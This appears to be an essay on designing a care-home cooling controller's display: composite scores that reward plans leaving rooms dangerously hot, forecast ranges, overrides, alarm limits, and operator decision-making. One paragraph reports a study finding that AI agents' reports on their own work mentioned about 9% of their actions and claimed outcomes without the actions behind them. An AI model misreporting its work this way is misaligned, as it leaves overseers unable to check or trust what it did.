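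Some evidence supports this simple format. Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, questioned a small group of energy specialists and managers, who tended to prefer visual and simple mathematical explanations and would accept some loss of accuracy for a model they could understand. These are stated preferences, and people don't always make better decisions with the display they like best.

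### How a score can rise while a room overheats

Many designers would instead put one large number at the top, such as "70% saved". This plan does save 14 of the usual 20 kWh by 19:00, but that figure leaves out the extra cooling in the evening and the two rooms that exceed their health limits.

Adding comfort to the score does not solve the problem. Suppose half the score is the percentage of energy saved by 19:00 and half is the percentage of room-hours within the health limits. Keeping every bedroom at 24 °C scores 50, because it saves no energy and breaks no limit. The controller's plan saves 70% of the energy but leaves Rooms 7 and 12 above their limits for a total of three of the 60 room-hours, so it scores the average of 70 and 95, or 82.5. The plan scores 32.5 points higher even though it makes Room 12 dangerously hot.

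The plan that protects both rooms saves 65% and has no violations, so it also scores 82.5. A manager comparing scores would see no reason to prefer it. If Room 12 reached 35 °C instead of 29.6 °C, the score would hardly change.

Published comparisons have the same weakness. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated five controllers in a five-zone office for a week in each of six combinations of climate and season. It ranked them by a score that gave equal weight to energy use and comfort violations. In all three June weeks, the rule-based controller had the fewest violations but ranked third, fourth and fifth. In New York, occupants were outside the comfort range 19.8% of the time under the rule-based controller and 34.4% of the time under the one ranked just above it.

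The rules had the most violations in the January weeks, but they were not the worst for comfort in June and did not rank last overall in every week. Bhatt and colleagues are therefore incorrect to write that the rules perform "worst across all cases". The published percentages combine all five zones, so one zone could account for most of the discomfort.

Energy use can also fall because of a setting that nobody is watching. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an office building in Berkeley, California, where MPC ran the heating and cooling for 104 days in total between 2020 and 2025. MPC used less energy in the last summer test, partly because the weather was mild and partly because its objective put slightly less weight on the temperature limits. The researchers had left it unattended for most of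 that test. No occupants complained, but a lack of complaints would be little reassurance in a care home.

### A forecast that assumes the cooling works

The forecast of 27.4 °C for Room 12 needs a range around it, which the software can calculate from its own past errors. If nine out of ten earlier forecasts for this room were within 0.8 °C, the screen shows 26.6 to 28.2 °C. The room could therefore pass 28 °C even under the plan that protects it. The manager can respond in ways the controller cannot, by closing the blinds or asking staff to invite the resident to the lounge.

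That range reflects ordinary afternoons, when the equipment worked. Three compressors had failed before the spring 2025 tests in Berkeley, although their control signals were at 100%. Once Zanetti and colleagues updated the controller with the cooling actually available, it drew cold outdoor air through the building all night, which reduced discomfort the next day. In an earlier test, staff closed the outdoor air dampers because of a wildfire, but the controller kept planning as if it could use outdoor air.

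In both cases, the forecast was wrong because the controller's model of the building was wrong, and more data on past errors would not have helped. The care home's screen should therefore show, beside the forecast, the measured temperature of the air leaving Room 12's cooling unit. If that air is warm when the unit should be at full power, the manager should ignore the forecast and call a technician.

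### What happened on other hot days

The next part of the screen lists past violations. For Room 12, it might show 40 minutes above the limit on Monday, with a peak of 28.3 °C, and two hours on Thursday, with a peak of 29.2 °C. A single total in kelvin-hours would hide the difference between the two days.

The screen should mark the hours with no recorded data, because an empty list may only mean that nobody was recording. For *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016) interviewed ten people who ran or advised on building systems at institutions with more than 870 buildings in total. One university stored sensor data for only three days. At another institution, staff had to start recording manually, and sometimes did so only after discovering a fault.

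If somebody raises Room 12's limit to 29 °C and the software recalculates the list, Monday's violation disappears. To prevent this, the record should keep the limit that applied at the time.

### Not measured

The screen also needs a short list of hazards for which the home has no sensor. Nobody can calculate these, so each entry names a person who might know:

| Not measured | Who to ask |
|---|---|
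| Humidity in the bedrooms | Care staff in the rooms |
| Whether residents are drinking enough | Care staff |
| New illnesses or medicines | Nurse |

Humidity is on the list because the air can get damper when the cooling stops, and a bedroom at 27 °C then feels hotter.

The entries on the list should depend on the decision, because people stop reading a list that never changes. A plan to reduce ventilation should bring up airborne infection, and a plan to lower the hot-water temperature should bring up Legionella. It also helps to show who gave the last answer and when, since "Nurse, today at 14:20" gives the manager much more information than a permanent warning in small print.

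### An override that ends safely

The manager decides to keep Rooms 7 and 12 at 24 °C. Before confirming, the manager sees this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Rooms 7 and 12 stay at 24 °C |
| Reason | Heart failure in Room 7, evening sun in Room 12 |
| Ends | 19:00, after confirmation |
| Cost of overriding | 1 kWh by 19:00, 0.3 kWh by midnight |
| Without the override | Room 7 reaches 27.0 °C, Room 12 reaches 29.6 °C |

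Operators forget overrides. A consultant told Balaji and colleagues that it was extremely common for temporary overrides to stay in place for weeks or years because operators were too busy to return to the underlying problem. The systems also had no place to record the reason for an override.

Some products now require the operator to type a comment before an override, according to *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?*, an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*. The article acknowledges that people can type gibberish. Picking from a few ready-made reasons, with a space for details, would take less effort, though a busy manager may just pick the first one.

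An energy manager in the interviews wanted operators to see the price as soon as they entered an override: "This is going to cost the university $40,000 this year, are you sure?" This warning would catch many forgotten fans. But it leaves out the risk of doing nothing, so the care home's screen needs both of the last two rows.

The extra energy an override uses depends heavily on how much of the building it affects. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) describes a simulated community centre where older people stayed until 22:00 on a cold day, but the controller reduced the heating from 20:00. When staff could tell the system that people were still there, the two hours of discomfort disappeared and the centre used 77 kWh more. That override kept a whole centre warm, while the manager's change affects two bedrooms. The data were synthetic, so the comparison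 shows only how widely the extra energy use can vary.

Mushkani would limit an operator's emergency stop to four hours and require a log and a review. A stop that began at 15:00 would just cover this afternoon, but one that began at 14:00 would end at 18:00, while the sun was still on Room 12.

Software can also release forgotten overrides automatically. *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats "override not released" as a standard fault and includes an automatic correction for it in field tests in Vancouver and Atlanta. Automatic release works well for a fan that a technician left at full speed, but it would be dangerous in Room 7, where the override protects somebody. When an override with a health reason reaches its end time, the screen should prompt the manager to renew it, and the system should keep the room cool until somebody responds.

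### Too many alarms

If the manager accepted the original plan at 15:00, 19 bedrooms would pass the 26 °C comfort limit at about 17:16. A system that raises an alarm for every crossing would then produce 19 alarms within minutes, all for a temperature rise the manager had already approved.

Other industries have worked out how many alarms a person can handle. The targets below come from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) by the IChemE Safety Centre, a safety body for the chemical industry. It takes them from the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from EEMUA 191, a British guide whose current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

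| Measure | Target per operator | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 every ten minutes | 144 a day |
| Busiest ten minutes | 10 at most | 19 at about 17:16 |
| Time with more alarms than one person can manage | Under 1% | Under 15 minutes a day |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Very few urgent alarms |

The average rate assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the figures apply to large process plants with central control rooms and that other sites need to adapt them. A plant operator watches the screen for a whole shift. If the care home's manager can spare half an hour a day for alarms, they could handle three a day at ten minutes each.

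Buildings can be very far from any such target. One operator showed Balaji and colleagues more than 100,000 accumulated alerts. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about eight working years to get through them. The software created an alert whenever a reading crossed a threshold and did not group alerts with the same cause.

The chemical industry defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. The 19 crossings don't require action, so the screen should record them silently. Room 12 does, but an alarm when it passes 28 °C would come too late. That would happen at about 17:42, when the room's cooling unit would already be at full power and lowering the setpoint would have no effect. A useful alarm has to be based on the forecast, so that it comes while the manager can still keep the room cool.

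### How much should the controller explain?

More detail could help the manager understand the plan, or it could make the two rows that matter harder to find. Most of the available evidence comes from other kinds of control room. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers people supervising autonomous ships, finds that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust.

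That result would be good for the care home if it also held there, because the manager needs to understand that Room 12 will overheat. Trust should depend on whether the controller is right, so a display that always raises trust encourages over-reliance.

The screen should also take its figures from the BMS, not from the controller's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied reports that AI agents wrote about their own work and found that they mentioned only about 9% of the agents' actions. The reports mostly described outcomes, and most of the unsupported claims were outcomes without the action that would have produced them. The study covered software agents in general, and a building controller with a fixed log is easier to check. But a summary such as "bedrooms kept comfortable" has the same defect, because the manager can't see from it which rooms, at what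 temperature or for how long.

### Choosing each time or setting limits in advance

Designers disagree about whether the manager should be making this decision at 15:00. Some would let operators choose the trade-off in each case, with a screen like this one. Others would set the limits in advance, let the controller work within them, and show operators only the exceptions.

The same building provides good evidence for both. *Operator-in-the-Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Evaluation* (Myer, 2025) reports on software used in a federal office building in Newark, New Jersey, between July 2021 and November 2022. The software recommended changes to reduce electricity demand, and the staff decided whether to make them.

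Staff received notice of 14 demand response events the day before and again on the morning of each event. They reduced the building's demand by an average of 76 kW, or 20%, and the events in 2022 saved $20,000. Nobody surveyed the occupants, but they made no additional requests for temperature changes. Staff in a focus group of five said they preferred making the decisions themselves to automatic control.

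The software also sent 29 alerts about approaching peaks in demand, each requiring action within 15 minutes. The staff did not respond in time to any of them, and had them turned off after about 90 days. Myer concludes that expecting operators to be in the right place at the right time is probably unrealistic. Air quality alerts arrived in the middle of the night, sometimes within minutes of each other, and the staff had those turned off too. The staff couldn't choose which alerts to receive, or when.

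The strongest argument for choosing each time is that people on site know things that no one has told the controller. The staff in Berkeley knew about the wildfire, and a nurse may know that a resident came back from hospital this morning. Facility managers in trials of Google's cooling controller could easily judge a situation but struggled to list every bad one in advance.

The main argument for setting limits in advance is that it saves staff time. All ten people Balaji and colleagues interviewed felt they had too few staff and too little money, and Google's operators asked for automation because approving each recommendation took too much work. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the care home saves about 87 cents by midnight. If the manager spends ten minutes on the decision, that works out to roughly $5 per hour of the manager's time, before counting any harm from a hurried choice.

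Health limits should be built into the controller rather than decided again every hot afternoon, when one mistake by a tired manager could expose the resident of Room 7 to too much heat. With the nurse's limits built in, the controller would never have proposed warming every room to 27 °C. Comfort is easier to leave to the manager's judgement, provided that there is time to use it. In Newark, a day's notice was enough and 15 minutes was not, but those results don't show whether the hour given to the care home's manager is enough. The controller could usually use the weather forecast to propose such a plan the day before.

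The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers, and the safest is to keep the bedrooms at 24 °C unless somebody accepts a warmer plan. Zech and colleagues similarly recommend that a controller return to cautious written rules when its data become too poor, which would cover a failed sensor in Room 12.

Someone still has to be responsible for limits set in advance. Mushkani proposes letting a board that includes community members suspend a city's automated system for up to 30 days, and a committee of residents and relatives could review the care home's limits in much the same way. The nurse would still make the daily changes. If the resident of Room 7 moves to Room 15 on Friday, the nurse has to move the 26 °C limit the same day.
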